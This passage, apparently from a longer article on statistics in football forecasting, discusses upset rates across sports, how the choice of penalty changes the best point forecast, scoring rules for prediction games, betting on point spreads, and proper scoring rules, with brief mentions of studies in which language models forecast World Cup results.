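| English football, top division | 1888–2005 | 0.452 | 24.6% | 32.9% |
| Major League Baseball | 1901–2005 | 0.441 | – | 44.1% |
| National Hockey League | 1917–2004 | 0.414 | 14.4% | 34.2% |
| National Basketball Association | 1946–2005 | 0.365 | – | 36.5% |
| National Football League (American football) | 1922–2004 | 0.364 | 1.6% | 35.6% |

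The last column removes the half-wins for ties, assuming that ties were as common in the counted games as in the whole league. This moves football from first place to last. Underdogs lose less often in English football than in basketball, but they also win slightly less often, because so many of their matches are draws. If ties are excluded, football's upset frequency is 0.436 and ice hockey's is 0.400, both still well above basketball's. So weaker teams do win more often in football if draws count as half-wins or are excluded, but not if only outright wins count.

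Leagues with less scoring don't always have more upsets. Baseball games have more runs than ice hockey games have goals, yet baseball has more upsets. Teams score far less often in American football than in basketball, but the upset frequency is almost the same.

The definition of an upset does not account for home advantage, although home teams won 54% of baseball games in 2005. It also does not account for the size of the gap between the teams, so it counts as an upset when a team with 49 wins and 50 losses beats one with 50 wins and 49 losses. When Ben-Naim and colleagues excluded games between teams whose winning fractions differed by less than 0.05, upset frequencies changed by less than 0.005 on average. Excluding the first half of each season, when records are least informative, changed them by less than 0.007.

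A win–loss record is still an imperfect guide to strength, particularly in the National Football League, where teams played an average of only 14 games a season. Misidentifying the underdog pushes the measured upset frequency towards one half. A more basic limitation is that the upset frequency can't distinguish the effect of low scoring from that of evenly matched teams, since a league of identical teams would have a frequency of one half at any scoring rate.

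### How often the better team loses

Skinner and Freeman use the final score to calculate the probability that the losing team was the better one on the day. They first treat every pair of scoring rates as equally plausible, then use Bayes' theorem to weight each pair by how well it explains the score. If the scores are independent and Poisson-distributed, and the winner scored a goals and the loser b, the chance that the loser had the higher scoring rate equals the chance of getting at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

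| Final score | Chance that the losing team was better |
|---|---|
| 1–0 | 25.0% |
| 2–0 | 12.5% |
| 2–1 | 31.3% |
| 3–0 | 6.3% |
| 3–1 | 18.8% |
| 3–2 | 34.4% |
| 4–1 | 10.9% |

A football team must win by three or four goals for us to be 90% sure that it was the better team. Only five of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup met that standard. In a higher-scoring sport, a score of 18–11 gives almost exactly 90% confidence, even though the winner scored less than twice as many goals as the loser.

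Across World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, the average chance of a misleading result was 20% for matches with a winner and 27% when draws were included. Skinner and Freeman think these figures are too low because the calculation treats all scoring rates as equally plausible, which allows for absurdly strong teams. A realistic range would put the two teams closer in strength and make misleading results more likely.

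They tested the 20% figure with groups of three teams that all played one another. If the better team always won, no group could produce a circle, in which each team beats one opponent and loses to the other. Suppose A is the best team, C is the worst, and the weaker team wins each match with probability w. A circle arises if C beats A and the better team wins the other two matches, with probability w(1−w)², or if A beats C and the weaker team wins the other two, with probability w²(1−w). The total is w(1−w), which is 16% when w is 20% and 25% when every match is a coin toss.

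The World Cup records contained 147 such triplets with no drawn match, and 17 of them (12%) formed a circle. Skinner and Freeman expected 23.5 ± 4.8, so the count is slightly low but within the range of chance. It does not support an error rate above 20%, which their more realistic assumptions would imply.

### Low scoring or close matching?

Evenly matched teams can make results uncertain at any scoring rate. In a sport with 29 goals a match, Z would be the same as in the football example if the stronger team scored about 17% more than the weaker one, instead of 64% more. A sport with many upsets might therefore have few goals, closely matched teams, or both.

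Data from North American leagues appear at first to support the explanation based on close matching. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) converted about a decade of betting odds into win probabilities and used them to estimate each team's strength from week to week. They then simulated games between randomly chosen teams at neutral grounds. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. These figures agree well with the upset frequencies that Ben-Naim and colleagues found using quite different methods. Compared with baseball, team strengths were 3.6 times as widely spread in basketball and 1.3 times as widely spread in ice hockey.

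Lopez and colleagues measure a team's strength by the logarithm of its odds of beating an average opponent, so their measure already includes the effect of the scoring rate. For two teams with scoring rates in the ratio 18 to 11, leaving out draws, the gap on this scale is 0.85 when the match averages 2.9 goals and 2.41 when it averages 29. Two leagues with the same differences in skill could therefore differ almost threefold in the measured spread of team strength. The study measures how uncertain results are, but it can't show how much of that uncertainty comes from low scoring. It also leaves out football.

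Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi try to separate the causes by comparing four sports. The last column of the table below shows whether the two teams' scores tend to rise together.

| Sport | Scoring rate | Variation in team strength | Dependence between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Low | Very high | Negligible |
| Rugby union | Moderate | Moderately high | Not known |
| Australian rules football | Moderately high | Low | None found |
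| Netball | Very high | Moderate | Yes |

The best evidence that low scoring itself contributes to football's upsets is that the sport's teams do not appear to be unusually evenly matched. Relative to the average number of wins, wins varied more between teams in England's Premier League than in the leagues chosen for the other three sports. The true differences between football teams are probably larger still, because luck affects results more in a low-scoring sport and tends to pull teams' records together.

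Upsets also depend on how evenly teams are matched, as Australian rules football shows. When two equal teams meet, each averages about 12 goals, worth six points apiece, and 14 "behinds", worth one. The league has a salary cap and a draft, and its teams are very even. Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi estimated the spread of team strengths for April 2019, and at a typical gap between two teams, the stronger scores about 24% more than the weaker. By the Z formula, the stronger team then wins about 73% of the time. If the scoring ratio were 18 to 11, it would win about 92% of the time.

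Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi's explanation for netball is less convincing. A match has about 100 goals, but the teams take turns to restart play, so their scores tend to rise together and the shared goals cancel out. A 24-goal match can be as uncertain as a three-goal one if 21 of its goals are shared, which requires a correlation of about 0.88 between the scores. By the same formula, a 100-goal match would need a correlation of 0.97, but netball's is typically 0.3 to 0.5. The researchers themselves say this is barely enough to make a six-goal contest as unpredictable as football. If netball results are very uncertain, that is probably in large part because the teams are closely matched.

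The widest comparison is also the hardest to reconcile with the scoring-rate argument. *Why is soccer so popular* (Vicente, Alleck and colleagues, 2024) compares results from major men's international tournaments in twelve sports. It ranks teams by their performance in earlier tournaments and calls a team weak if it ranked well below its opponent. The underdog score is the share of these matches that the weak team won or drew, averaged over tournaments.

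| Sport | Underdog score | Goals or points per minute of play |
|---|---|---|
| Water polo | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Football | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Field hockey | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Ice hockey | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Basketball | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Volleyball | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Handball | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Futsal | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Cricket | 0.15 | – |
| Lacrosse | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rugby | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Roller hockey | 0.05 | 0.20 |

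Football is near the top, as expected, but water polo has almost the same underdog score with nearly 20 times as many goals per minute. Vicente and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between infrequent scoring and underdog success, the opposite of what the scoring-rate argument predicts. The correlation is about −0.1, but it is close to zero without basketball, where scoring is far more frequent than in any other sport on the list.

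This comparison doesn't hold the gap between the teams constant. The cut-off for a weak team was the median difference in rank for each sport, which was 2.5 places in water polo and 7 in football, so a "weak" water polo team might be nearly as good as its opponent. Counting a draw as a full success also favours football. A few nations being much better than the rest may explain weak teams' low success rates in rugby and roller hockey, since infrequent scoring cannot produce many upsets when the gap is that large.

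### Is football becoming more predictable?

Changes within one sport help separate the two explanations, because the scoring rate may stay the same while the gap between teams widens. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that English football became less competitive over the 60 years to 2005. American football became more competitive, which they credit to revenue sharing, the draft and harder schedules for strong teams. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) reports no clear long-term trend in North American basketball or ice hockey.

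In *Football is becoming more predictable*, Maimone and Yasseri (2021) examined almost 88,000 matches in eleven European leagues from 1993 to 2019. They rated teams from their recent results, giving more credit for beating strong opponents, and used the difference in ratings to predict each match. They left out draws. They measured predictability as the chance that the home team's rating advantage is greater in a randomly chosen home win than in a randomly chosen away win. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

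Predictability rose in the leagues of England, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Scotland and Spain. It stayed fairly stable in Belgium and Italy, and fell in Greece and Turkey before recovering somewhat. The leagues were converging on a predictability of about 0.75, so there was still plenty of room for upsets in 2019, even though football had become more predictable.

Maimone and Yasseri think money is the cause, since winning clubs grow richer and buy better players. In every league, predictability was higher in seasons when the final points were more unequal, with correlations from 0.41 in Belgium to 0.87 in Spain. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures come from the same results. When favourites win more often, the final points become more unequal, whether or not money is the reason.

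## When is a single value enough, and which value should it be?

A single value is enough when the decision depends on nothing else in the distribution. Someone who has to name the winner needs only the most likely result, and someone who has to bet on one side of a margin needs only the median margin. The best value to report depends on the penalty for being wrong, so people in prediction contests with different scoring rules should sometimes pick different scores for the same match.

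### Three penalties, three best guesses

The mean, median and mode of the 1.8-goal team's score (1.8, 2 and 1) are each the best forecast under a different penalty.

Under squared error, the average penalty for a forecast x is the variance of the score plus (mean − x)², so the best forecast is the mean. Under absolute error, the penalty is the size of the miss. Raising the forecast slightly increases the penalty when the team scores less than the forecast and reduces it by the same amount when the team scores more. The best forecast therefore has half the probability on each side, so it is the median. If only exact hits count, the best forecast is the most likely score, the mode.

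| Forecast for the team | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (mean) | 1.80 | 1.07 | 0% |
| 2 (median) | 1.84 | 1.06 | 26.8% |
| 1 (mode) | 2.44 | 1.13 | 29.8% |

Judging forecasters by a penalty they didn't know about can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the prices arose always forecast the true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error when each miss was divided by the forecast. Most prices were low and a few were very high, so the median was less than half the mean, and the mean was the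 wrong summary to report for the last two measures.

The same thing can happen in football. A weak team that averages 0.6 goals per match fails to score in 55% of its matches, so its median is zero. Always forecasting no goals for this team gives an average absolute error of 0.60, while forecasting the true rate gives 0.66. Forecasting zero has the lower error for any team with a rate below about 0.69, and it requires no other knowledge of the team.

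Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the penalty in advance or asking them for a particular summary, such as the mean, and then using a penalty that suits it. Forecasters who are asked only for a "best prediction" are told neither the penalty nor which summary to give.

### Which scoreline to pick

For the match with scoring rates of 1.8 and 1.1, three scorelines are reasonable picks. The most likely scoreline is 1–1. The most likely result is a home win, and the most likely home win is 1–0. Rounding the two means gives 2–1, which is also the pair of medians. The three scorelines are almost equally likely, but picking 1–1 gets the result right only 23% of the time, compared with 54% for 1–0 or 2–1.

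Prediction games differ in how much more they reward an exact score than a correct result. An exact score is worth four times as much as a correct result in the BBC's game, and two and a half times as much in Sky Sports' Super Six. Superbru gives 3 points for an exact score, 1.5 for a correct result with a close score, and 1 for any other correct result. A score is close if the pick is one goal out for one team, or one goal too high or too low for both.

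Studies of language models have used similar rules. Varghese and colleagues used the rules of the UEFA Predictor, a game run by European football's governing body, which gives 3 points for the result and 1 each for the first team's goals, the second team's goals and the goal difference. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, based their rules on the prediction site Kicktipp and gave 5 points for the exact score, 2 for the goal difference or 1 for the result. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) adds up 5 points for the exact score, 3 for the result, 2 for the winner and 1 for the goal difference. Since a draw has no winner, predicting the exact score earns 9 points for a draw and 11 for a win.

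The grid gives the average number of points each pick would earn.

| Rule | 1–1 | 1–0 | 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (40 exact, 10 result) | 5.58 | 8.35 | 8.32 |
| Super Six (5 exact, 2 result) | 0.79 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Superbru (3 exact, 1.5 close, 1 result) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| UEFA Predictor (up to 6) | 1.59 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Kicktipp style (5 exact, 2 difference, 1 result) | 0.79 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
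| *AI World Cup 2026* (up to 11) | 1.47 | 3.42 | 3.41 |

The most likely scoreline is the worst of the three picks under every rule in the table. Choosing between 1–0 and 2–1 hardly matters except in Superbru, where 2–1 does better because it is close to four other home wins (1–0, 2–0, 3–1 and 3–2), while 1–0 is close to only two.

A draw is often a poor pick even for evenly matched teams. If each team is expected to score 1.26 goals, a draw has a 27% chance and each team has a 37% chance of winning. In the BBC's game, 1–1 then earns 6.5 points on average and 1–0 earns 6.7. Under the Kicktipp-style rule, 1–1 is slightly better, averaging 0.92 points against 0.88 for 1–0, because anyone who correctly predicts a draw also has the right goal difference.

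At the 2026 World Cup, the ranking of forecasters depended on the scoring rule. Varghese and colleagues used as a baseline a fixed list of scores with 1–1 as its first choice for every match. That pick predicted the exact score more often than any of the three language-model forecasters, but it averaged 1.8 points per match under the UEFA rule, compared with 2.7 to 3.1 for the language models.

Measuring the distance between two scorelines still requires choosing a rule. Foulley and Celeux (2018), in *A penalty criterion for score forecasting in soccer*, consider a match that ends 2–1. Adding up the squared errors for the two teams gives a penalty of 4 for a 0–1 forecast and 5 for 0–0, even though 0–1 has the wrong team winning and 0–0 is a draw. They propose a penalty of 0 for the right result, 1 for confusing a win with a draw and 2 for picking the wrong winner, plus an amount below 1 for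 the distance between the scores. For the 2–1 match, the penalty is then 0.07 for a 3–1 forecast, 1.10 for 1–1 and 2.14 for 1–2.

The main part of this penalty is an absolute error on the scale of win, draw and loss, so it favours the median result. A home win is the median only if its chance is above 50%. If the chances are 45% for a home win, 28% for a draw and 27% for an away win, the average absolute error is 0.72 for picking a draw and 0.82 for picking a home win, even though a home win is by far the most likely result. A draw is a safe choice under this penalty because it is never more than one step from the actual result. Foulley and Celeux accept that any such choice of penalty is largely arbitrary.

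### Pundits, players and a model over 760 matches

Reade and colleagues compared picks and probabilities for all 760 Premier League matches of the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. The picks came from Mark Lawrenson of the BBC, Paul Merson of Sky Sports, and samples of Superbru players (50 in the first season and 150 in the second). The probabilities came from bookmakers' odds and from a bivariate Poisson model. Before each round, they refitted the model to the past year's results, using information such as recent form, league position and Elo ratings.

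They turned the model's probabilities into picks by three rules. The first takes the likeliest scoreline. The second finds the likeliest result and takes the likeliest scoreline that gives it. Because a draw is rarely the likeliest result, the second rule seldom picks one, so the third rule switches to a draw when the three results have nearly equal chances. It measures this by the entropy

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

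where the p's are the chances of the three results. Entropy is highest, at 1.099, when each chance is one third, and the rule picks a draw when it is above 1.09. The match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1 has an entropy of 1.01, so the third rule keeps the home win.

The table gives the number of correct picks out of 380 matches in each season.

| Source of picks | Exact scores, 2016–17 | Exact scores, 2017–18 | Results, 2016–17 | Results, 2017–18 |
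|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, likeliest scoreline | 43 | 40 | 172 | 183 |
| Model, likeliest scoreline for the likeliest result | 48 | 40 | 216 | 198 |
| Model, as above but with draws in close matches | 45 | 44 | 197 | 194 |
| Lawrenson | 44 | 48 | 215 | 192 |
| Merson | 40 | 29 | 220 | 197 |

The average Superbru player got about 9% of exact scores and 50% of results right. Over the two seasons, the model's most likely scorelines gave the correct result 355 times, slightly fewer than the 360 from picking a home win every time. The second rule got 414 results right from the same probabilities, so they contained far more information about the result than the most likely scorelines conveyed. The second rule also got five more exact scores, but that was luck, because no other pick has a better chance of being exactly right than the most likely scoreline.

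Luck also makes it hard to rank the forecasters on exact scores. With an 11% chance of a hit in each of 760 matches, the number of hits has a standard deviation of about nine, so Lawrenson's 92 exact scores and the first rule's 83 could easily come from equally good forecasters.

The ranking changed with the scoring rule. In 2016–17, Reade and colleagues ranked 55 sets of picks, from 50 players, two pundits and three versions of the model. The model's most likely scorelines tied for 8th on exact scores, tied for 17th under the BBC's rule, ranked 29th under Sky's, tied for 33rd under Superbru's and ranked 52nd on results alone. The picks for the most likely result ranked between 1st and 6th on all five measures. The most likely scorelines did better under Foulley and Celeux's penalty, as one would expect, since it penalises draws lightly. By that penalty, the most likely scorelines ranked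 49th of 155 in the second season, and the picks for the most likely result ranked 81st.

Forecasters may also adapt their picks to the scoring rules of their own competition. In both seasons, Lawrenson ranked higher under the BBC's rule than under Sky's, while Merson ranked higher under Sky's. Reade and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that the rules affected people's picks. The evidence is weak because Merson was better at predicting results than exact scores, so he would rank higher under Sky's rule even if he hadn't adapted to it.

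How often people pick a scoreline is a poor guide to how likely they think it is. Lawrenson predicted a 2–0 home win in about 30% of matches, but only 8% ended that way. Superbru players picked 0–0 about 2% of the time, while 7% to 8% of matches were goalless. The players weren't necessarily wrong to pick 0–0 so rarely. If the two teams' scores are independent, 0–0 is the most likely scoreline only when both teams have scoring rates below 1 goal per match, so even a perfect forecaster would rarely pick it.

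Reade and colleagues also calculated the return from betting the same amount on every pick. Backing Lawrenson's predicted results would have earned 20% in the first season and 4% in the second, but backing his exact scores would have lost 11% and 8%. The comparison favours results because the calculation used the best available odds for results but average odds for scorelines. Bookmakers also build a larger margin into scoreline odds, about 12% compared with 3% for results.

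### Do picks add anything to probabilities?

Prediction-game rules can't compare a pick with a distribution, since a distribution doesn't name a score. Reade and colleagues therefore used an encompassing test, which asks whether one forecast predicts another's errors. For each scoreline in each match, they recorded 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and subtracted the probability that forecaster A had given it. They then fitted the equation

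error of A = θ + φ × forecast of B + noise

where a pick counts as a forecast of 1 for the chosen scoreline and 0 for every other. If φ is zero, B adds nothing to A. If B adds nothing to A but A does predict B's errors, then A encompasses B, meaning that a forecaster who has A can ignore B. If each predicts the other's errors, a combination should do better than either alone.

They treated φ as different from zero if it was more than 3.8 times its standard error, a strict threshold suited to their 61,560 observations. When they tested whether each forecaster's predictions helped explain the model's errors, this ratio was 1.8 for the bookmakers, 1.5 for the Superbru players as a group, 2.2 for Merson and 5.8 for Lawrenson. The model's forecasts also predicted the errors of all four. By this test, the model encompassed the bookmakers and the players, but Lawrenson's forecasts could still have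 improved it. The scorelines he chose happened more often than the model predicted.

The model's advantage over the bookmakers may come from giving likely scorelines higher probabilities, rather than from better information about the teams. The bookmakers were too cautious: scorelines they gave a 10% chance happened about 11% of the time, so higher probabilities alone could predict some of their errors. In a separate regression that allowed the probabilities to be rescaled, the bookmakers' probabilities explained 6.3% of the variation in outcomes and the model's explained 5.2%.

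The same objection doesn't explain Lawrenson's contribution, because the model erred in the other direction. Scorelines it gave a 10% chance happened about 9% of the time, so if Lawrenson had merely picked likely scorelines, they should have happened less often than the model predicted. The test cannot show what information he had that was missing from the model.

Picks do badly in the opposite direction partly because the test treats each one as a 100% forecast, even though a person who picks 1–1 doesn't believe that score is certain. A probability of 100% is far too high for any scoreline, so almost any sensible set of probabilities will predict the resulting errors. Finding that a pick adds to a model is therefore more informative than finding that a model adds to a pick.

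### Choosing a side and deciding whether to bet

Someone betting on the winning margin needs only one number for part of the decision. In American football, the bookmaker posts a point spread, which is an estimate of the winning margin, not a measure of variance. If the home team's spread is 6, a bet on the home team pays out when it wins by more than 6, and a bet on the visitors pays out otherwise.

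Dmochowski (2023), in *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting*, worked out what a bettor needs to know. The usual terms are to risk $110 to win $100, or 91 cents of profit per dollar staked. If p is the chance that the home team beats the spread, the expected profits per dollar are

home bet: 0.91p − (1 − p)

away bet: 0.91(1 − p) − p

The home bet is better whenever the home team has more than a one-half chance of covering the spread, which happens when the spread is below the median home margin. The bettor needs only the median to choose a side, and an inaccurate estimate of it is good enough if it falls on the same side of the spread as the true median.

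The mean margin of victory can favor the wrong side of a spread bet. In Dmochowski's example, a home team has won three identical matches by 3, 7 and 35 points, and the spread for the next is 10. The mean margin is 15, which suggests backing the home team. But the median is 7, and the home team won by more than 10 points in only one of the three matches, so the visitors are the better bet.

A bettor can still lose money by backing the better side. At odds of 1.91, a bet is profitable on average only if its chance of winning is above 1/1.91, or 52.4%. If the home team's chance of beating the spread is between 47.6% and 52.4%, bets on both sides lose on average, and the bettor should not bet. When the spread equals the median margin, for example, a bet on either side loses an average of 4.5% of the stake. To check whether the spread is in this range, the bettor needs the margins that the home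 team has a 47.6% and a 52.4% chance of exceeding, as well as the median.

Dmochowski then examined 5,412 regular-season National Football League games from 2002 to 2022. He grouped games by spread, kept the 21 groups with at least 100 games, and estimated each group's median margin. The spreads accounted for 86% of the variation in those medians. In 20 of the 21 groups, the data were consistent with a spread inside the range where neither bet is profitable. The exception was a home spread of 5, which was too high for an estimated median of 2.4. One exception in 21 groups could well be due to chance.

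The range is narrow, however, and was only about a point and a half wide in many of the groups. If the spread was one point away from the median, betting on the better side would have earned about 2% on average, rising to 9% for two points and 15% for three. Earning these profits would require already knowing the true median, and it is hard to find out which games have a wrong spread. Dmochowski also smoothed the margins before calculating the profits, although American football games end with margins such as 3 and 7 unusually often. The averages are therefore less reliable for one-point errors near those margins.

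For a bet on who wins, the odds vary greatly from game to game, so the bettor needs a different point on the distribution each time. Dmochowski concludes that this may require estimating the whole distribution. He adds that his method doesn't transfer directly to the usual football bet on a home win, draw or away win, because it treats the margin as continuous and so gives a draw zero probability.

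Low scoring also makes the median too coarse for judging betting odds in football. The median goal difference is +1 in the match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1, but it would also be +1 if the home team's chance of winning were 51% or 70%. Backing the home team in this match loses 3% on average at a payout of $1.80 per dollar staked and earns 5% at $1.95. Backing the draw at $4.50 earns 4% on average, even though a home win is more than twice as likely. A bettor needs the probabilities of all three results to compare these bets.

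### What a pick costs in a low-scoring game

Picks for the 2026 World Cup were right about the result much more often than the exact score. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI systems, which got between 59% and 71% of results right but only 10% to 17% of exact scores. A bookmaker's favourites were right for 68% of results and 16% of exact scores, and the most popular picks in a group of fans were right for 70% and 16%.

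A strong favourite made the result easier to predict, but not the exact score. When the betting market gave one result at least a 65% chance, the systems correctly predicted an average of 76% of results and 10% of exact scores. When no result had more than a 50% chance, they averaged 55% and 14%. A strong team's goals are harder to predict because the most likely number has a 37% chance when a team is expected to score 1 goal, but only 22% when it is expected to score 3. A weak opponent's goals are easier to predict, which partly offsets this.

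Someone who only has to name the winner therefore loses little by using a pick. The pick also stays the same under most changes to the model. The home team, for example, was the favourite in every version of the 1.8 v 1.1 forecast considered earlier. A distribution can answer more questions, but some of the answers, such as the chance of five or more goals, depend much more on its assumed shape.

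A forecaster's pick can also change without a change in its beliefs. Schröder and colleagues asked seven language models to forecast all 104 World Cup matches, sometimes giving the scoreline first and sometimes the probabilities. The order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the probabilities. But when the models gave probabilities first, they picked 1–1 about four percentage points more often, even though their average probability of a draw was slightly lower. Their picks also disagreed more often with the result they had given the highest probability. Anyone who saw only the scorelines would have thought that the models gave draws a higher probability.

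Schröder and colleagues suggest that a scoreline may be easier to communicate, and that probabilities may be more useful for decisions because they show the alternatives. A short list of scorelines with their probabilities is a compromise. For the match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1, the list would be 1–1 at 10.9%, 1–0 at 9.9% and 2–1 at 9.8%, for a total of 31%. In the World Cup matches that Varghese and colleagues followed, the three most likely scorelines according to the betting market had a combined probability of 36% on average. The list is short enough to remember, and its percentages show that some other score is more likely than not. The chance of a home win would have to be given separately.

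## How can a distribution be judged when each match gives only one score?

A single match can't show whether a 54% chance was right, so analysts judge probability forecasts over many matches. After each match they calculate a penalty from the stated probabilities and the actual result, then average the penalties. If they choose the penalty well, a forecaster gets the lowest average by stating the true probabilities. The method is reliable, but it can take a thousand matches to separate two good forecasters, far more than the 104 in a World Cup.

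### Three penalties for a probability forecast

The 1.8 v 1.1 match gives chances of about 54% for the favourite, 23% for a draw and 23% for the underdog. Call the three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, in that order, and let o₁, o₂ and o₃ be 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the others. The three most common penalties in football forecasting are

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

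logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

ranked probability score = ½ × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₁ + p₂ − o₁ − o₂)²]

Lower is better for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the ranked probability score (RPS). The Brier score runs from 0 to 2 and compares the probability of each possible result with what happened. The logarithmic score, also called log loss or the ignorance score, uses only the probability given to the actual result. The RPS compares running totals of the probabilities with what happened, so it takes account of the order of the results, with a draw between a win for one team and a win for the other.

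The table compares the 54/23/23 forecast with a pick of the favourite, treated as a 100% forecast.

| Result | Brier, 54/23/23 | Brier, certain pick | Log, 54/23/23 | Log, certain pick | RPS, 54/23/23 | RPS, certain pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite wins | 0.32 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.94 | 2 | 1.47 | infinite | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Underdog wins | 0.94 | 2 | 1.47 | infinite | 0.44 | 1 |
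| Average if 54/23/23 is true | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.01 | infinite | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The certain pick gets a perfect score 54% of the time but does much worse on average. Its Brier score of 0.92 is also worse than the 0.67 of someone who knows nothing and gives each result one chance in three. Under the logarithmic score, one wrong pick makes the average infinitely bad, however many other picks are right, because it gave zero probability to the result that occurred.

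### Why honesty gives the best average

If the true probabilities are p and the forecaster states q, the average Brier score is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃)] + [(q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + (q₃ − p₃)²]

The first bracket depends only on the match, and is 0.603 here. The second is the penalty for stating probabilities other than the true ones, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who exaggerates the favourite's chance by saying 70/15/15 adds 0.038. The certain pick adds 0.317, for a total of 0.92.

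Penalties with this property are called proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score and the RPS are also proper, but a scoring rule can easily lack this property. Suppose a competition awards each forecaster the probability they gave to the actual result. Stating 54/23/23 then earns 0.54² + 0.23² + 0.23², or 0.40, on average, while claiming to be certain of the favourite earns 0.54, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate.

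The first bracket also means that scores from different competitions aren't comparable. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.60 on matches like this one, but only 0.27 on matches where the true chances are 85/10/5, so a low average may reflect one-sided fixtures instead of skill.

### Should a near miss count?

In 2012 Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued that a rule for scoring football forecasts should take account of the order of the possible results. A team that leads by one goal is one goal away from a draw and two away from a defeat, so they reasoned that after a home win, probability placed on a draw deserves more credit than probability placed on an away win. They invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and argued that one forecast in each pair was better. Of the rules they compared, only the ranked probability score (RPS) gave the better score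 to their choice in all five. The RPS has since become perhaps the most widely used rule for football.

In two of their forecast pairs, both for matches the home team won, Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first forecast.

| Forecast (home/draw/away) | Brier | Logarithmic | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 | 0.245 | 0.511 | 0.091 |
| 60/15/25 | 0.245 | 0.511 | 0.111 |
| 57/33/10 | 0.304 | 0.562 | 0.097 |
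| 60/20/20 | 0.240 | 0.511 | 0.100 |

In the second pair, the forecast with the better RPS assigned a lower probability to the actual result than the other forecast did. Constantinou and Fenton defended this with the example of a gambler betting that the away team won't win. The first forecast puts the chance of winning that bet at 90% and the second at 80%.

Edward Wheatcroft disputes all this in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*. He mainly objects that one result can't show which forecast was better. If a home win had really been certain, the RPS would still give the 57% forecast a better score than the 60% one. A gambler interested only in whether the away team wins should score that yes-or-no forecast separately. The RPS ranking is also fragile, since moving three percentage points from the draw to the away win, to make 57/30/13, would reverse it.

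All three rules are proper, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should state them whichever rule applies. The disagreement is therefore limited to how to rank forecasters who are all somewhat wrong, and how quickly a better forecaster pulls ahead.

Wheatcroft tested the second point with two simulations. In the first, he drew a series of match results for each of the five pairs of forecasts, with each forecast equally likely to be the true one in any match. One forecaster always knew which was true, and the other always stated the wrong one. He counted how often each rule gave the better average score to the forecaster who knew. The logarithmic score did best for almost every number of matches with the 57/33/10 pair, and it did at least slightly better than the other rules with most of the other pairs. The RPS did much worse than the other rules with the 60/25/15 pair.

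That last result arises from how the scores handle home wins. Both forecasts in the pair give a home win a 60% chance, so a home win is no evidence for either. The two forecasts then have equal Brier and logarithmic scores, but the RPS is better by 0.02 for the forecast with the likelier draw. This difference adds noise to the comparison in 60% of matches.

The second simulation used probabilities from the betting odds for 39,343 English matches. Wheatcroft took one match's probabilities as the truth, drew a result from them, and gave the rival forecaster the probabilities of a similar match. When the two forecasts differed by no more than 2.5 percentage points on average, the logarithmic score identified the true one most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With larger differences, the logarithmic score still tended to identify the true forecast most often, but the other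 two scores performed about equally well.

These results support the logarithmic score less strongly than they seem to, because both simulations include a forecaster who is exactly right. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most efficient way to tell a true distribution from a false one is to compare the probabilities each gave to what happened, as the logarithmic score does. Real forecasters are all wrong to some degree, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of error each rule penalizes most.

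Differences in the logarithmic score are also easy to interpret. If one forecaster's average score is 0.05 lower than another's, that forecaster gave the actual results about 5% more probability, as a geometric average. The drawback is that the penalty is infinite when a result given zero probability occurs. A forecaster who rounds a 0.3% chance down to zero can therefore ruin their average with one match.

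### Calibration

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a separate check. To test it, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share of its events that happened.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose the home team's true chances of a win, draw or loss are 70/20/10 in half of a league's matches and 10/20/70 in the other half. A forecaster who says 40/20/40 before every match is perfectly calibrated, because the home team wins 40% of matches overall, draws 20% and loses 40%. But their Brier score averages 0.64, against 0.46 for someone who gives the true chances for each match (lower is better). Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to distinguish matches.

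Measuring calibration also takes a lot of data. If a forecaster gives the favourite a 60% chance in each of 50 matches, luck alone typically moves the share of wins by about 7 percentage points either way. Cutting that to 2.5 points takes nearly 400 matches with forecasts of about 60%.

### How many matches does it take?

Suppose the favourite's true chances of a win, draw and loss are 54%, 23% and 23% in every match. One forecaster gives exactly those chances, while another underestimates the favourite's scoring rate by 0.2 goals and gives 49%, 25% and 26%. An error of that size is common even when the forecaster has a full season of results.

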